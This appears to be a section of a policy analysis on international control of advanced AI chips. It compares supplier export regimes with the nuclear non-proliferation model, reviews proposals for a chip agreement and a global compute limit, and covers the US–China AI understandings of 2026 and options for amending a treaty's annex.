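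Suppliers reply that no treaty obliges them to make a particular sale, and that the right to nuclear energy depends on keeping the promise not to build weapons. They also argue that inspectors may catch a buyer that intends to cheat only after it has the equipment. A cartel restricts sales to raise its members' profits, whereas an exporter that obeys a guideline usually loses money.

The last argument is a good one for most licence refusals, but it doesn't cover every policy. The enrichment ban that President Bush proposed would have protected existing fuel producers from new competitors. The United States now takes 25% on sales of H200 chips to China, and it considered making large foreign buyers invest in American data centres. Those terms bring the supplier money or business, so the word "cartel" fits them better than it fits most licence refusals. Science and Technology Daily calls the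 San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle", and their declaration gives that charge some support because it treats economic leverage as a security harm.

A supplier group could answer part of the complaint by keeping commercial demands out of its conditions and telling refused buyers what they would have to change. But it would stop being a supplier group if it gave buyers a say in the rules, so buyers who want a say need a treaty or something like one.

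### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only a few suppliers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could join if they met safeguards set by a new International AI Agency, Belfield's counterpart to the IAEA. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China.

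Members would regulate their largest training runs and track their most advanced chips. In exchange, they could import those chips in large quantities, and non-members could not. The agreement would not affect ordinary computing, because it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

Belfield would introduce the checks in stages. Chip companies would first report sales and transfers to a registry, which could start with just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Auditors would then visit a random sample of suppliers and data centres. Later chips would have built-in security features. Suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last stage.

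The penalty for cheating could be stronger than in the nuclear case. A centrifuge plant keeps working after its supplier cuts off the buyer, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones would struggle to compete at the frontier.

Belfield admits that critics may see in his plan the same unfair division as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE could resent it. He answers the Chinese objection by saying that existing controls cut China off, while his agreement would offer a way back in. His plan is also fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the suppliers would accept the safeguards themselves. US officials may find this the hardest part to accept, since President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China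 leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In 2024 he described chip smuggling as relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency as years, if not decades, away. Later smuggling estimates and Huawei's growing sales have weakened both claims.

Taiwan would face legal obstacles to signing a treaty, just as it cannot join the supplier regimes. There is a precedent for working around this, since the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

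The plan's central trade condition does not need a treaty. The nuclear suppliers introduced their full-scope safeguards condition through a guideline, and the five chip suppliers could do the same. However, they lack an agency to inspect the data centres.

### A global limit on training

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing power. The regime is meant to be global, so it would have to include China. Belfield offers governments chips in return for safeguards, whereas the main benefit to a government under this regime would be the assurance that its rivals had stopped too.

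The common threshold would be a number of operations, and the paper mentions 10²⁵ as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed number too high, so an expert panel would meet regularly to revise the threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computing power, which is a clearer rule for revision than Wassenaar has had for computers.

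A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be hard to police. About 2,900 H100s could reach it in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, and many data centres have more than that. The limit would also miss some capable models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the limit, based on the company's reported chip-hours and the same 40% of peak speed.

The proposal would enforce the threshold through a chip registry, customer checks and limits built into the chips. For example, a chip might stop after a set number of operations or need a licence code to keep running. Governments would also control exports and could cap chip production.

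### Which checks are feasible

Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-step scale, from usable now to speculative. The table applies his ratings to the main checks in the two proposals.

| Check | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and inspections | Yes | Yes | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Yes | Yes | Near-term |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Yes | Near-term |
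| Location checks | Yes | Yes | Near-term in software, research needed for secure hardware |
| Counting or capping operations on the chip | No | Yes | Research needed |
| Remote shutdown or licence codes | Yes | Yes | Research needed |
| Limits on linking chips together | Yes | Yes | Speculative on the chip itself |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Yes | No | Speculative |

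Belfield's first two stages are therefore feasible, but the global limit depends much more on technology that does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. Counting from his paper in April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, and a government that distrusted the scheme could buy chips without the counters.

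Inspectors could start with cruder methods. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy. But researchers got that result with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

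Ansari argues that checks need to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, which is also how the IAEA works. This is a sensible standard for an agreement between governments, because a broken seal gives the other governments a reason to act, but it is less useful against a smuggler who has already disappeared with the chips.

### The United States–China understandings

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China each announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a plan to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither agreement covers exports. The two governments published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording is almost identical, except that the American text says "super intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump,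 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the American term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. VOA reported that by mid-November the incident channel was not yet working and officials still relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline running about ten weeks after they signed a memorandum with its technical details in June 1963.

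The November understanding is even looser. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen summit that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent mentioned other safeguards without describing them. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In China's published account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to stay under human control.

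From the loosest commitment to the firmest, the instruments line up roughly like this:

1. An oral understanding described by one side (military AI, November 2026)
2. Matching statements that each side publishes itself (the incident channel, September 2026)
3. A declaration that all participants sign (San Francisco, November 2026)
4. Guidelines with a control list and licensing criteria (the supplier regimes)
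5. A treaty without inspectors (the Arms Trade Treaty)
6. A treaty with inspectors (the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention)

A rule on human involvement would be very hard to verify at any of these levels, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. The incident channel needs less verification, and regular use could build some of the trust that inspections would later require. The channel has had no visible effect on trade so far. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best AI chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

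### A treaty with a list that suppliers update

Governments can combine a treaty with voluntary guidelines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to require safeguards, and the supplier countries in the Zangger Committee keep the list of equipment that triggers this duty. Resolution 1540 similarly imposes a duty and leaves the details to lists that others maintain.

An AI treaty could use the same division. Its main text would require members to license exports of advanced chips and admit inspectors to large data centres. An annex would give the numbers, such as a limit on total processing performance. If the treaty borrowed the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing the annex, an uncontested change would take about a year: 90 days for a recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before it took effect. That is roughly the time between generations of AI chips, so negotiators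 would probably want shorter deadlines.

They would also have to decide who votes. If every member had an equal vote, buyers would outnumber suppliers and could loosen the limits. If only suppliers voted, the cartel objection would return. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits then bind all parties without ratification. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities of suppliers and buyers.

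Suppliers could agree on a control list first and negotiate a treaty later. The Australia Group began in 1985, eight years before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the group kept its controls after the convention took effect, so buyers of AI chips would have good reason to insist that a treaty specify which supplier controls would end and when.
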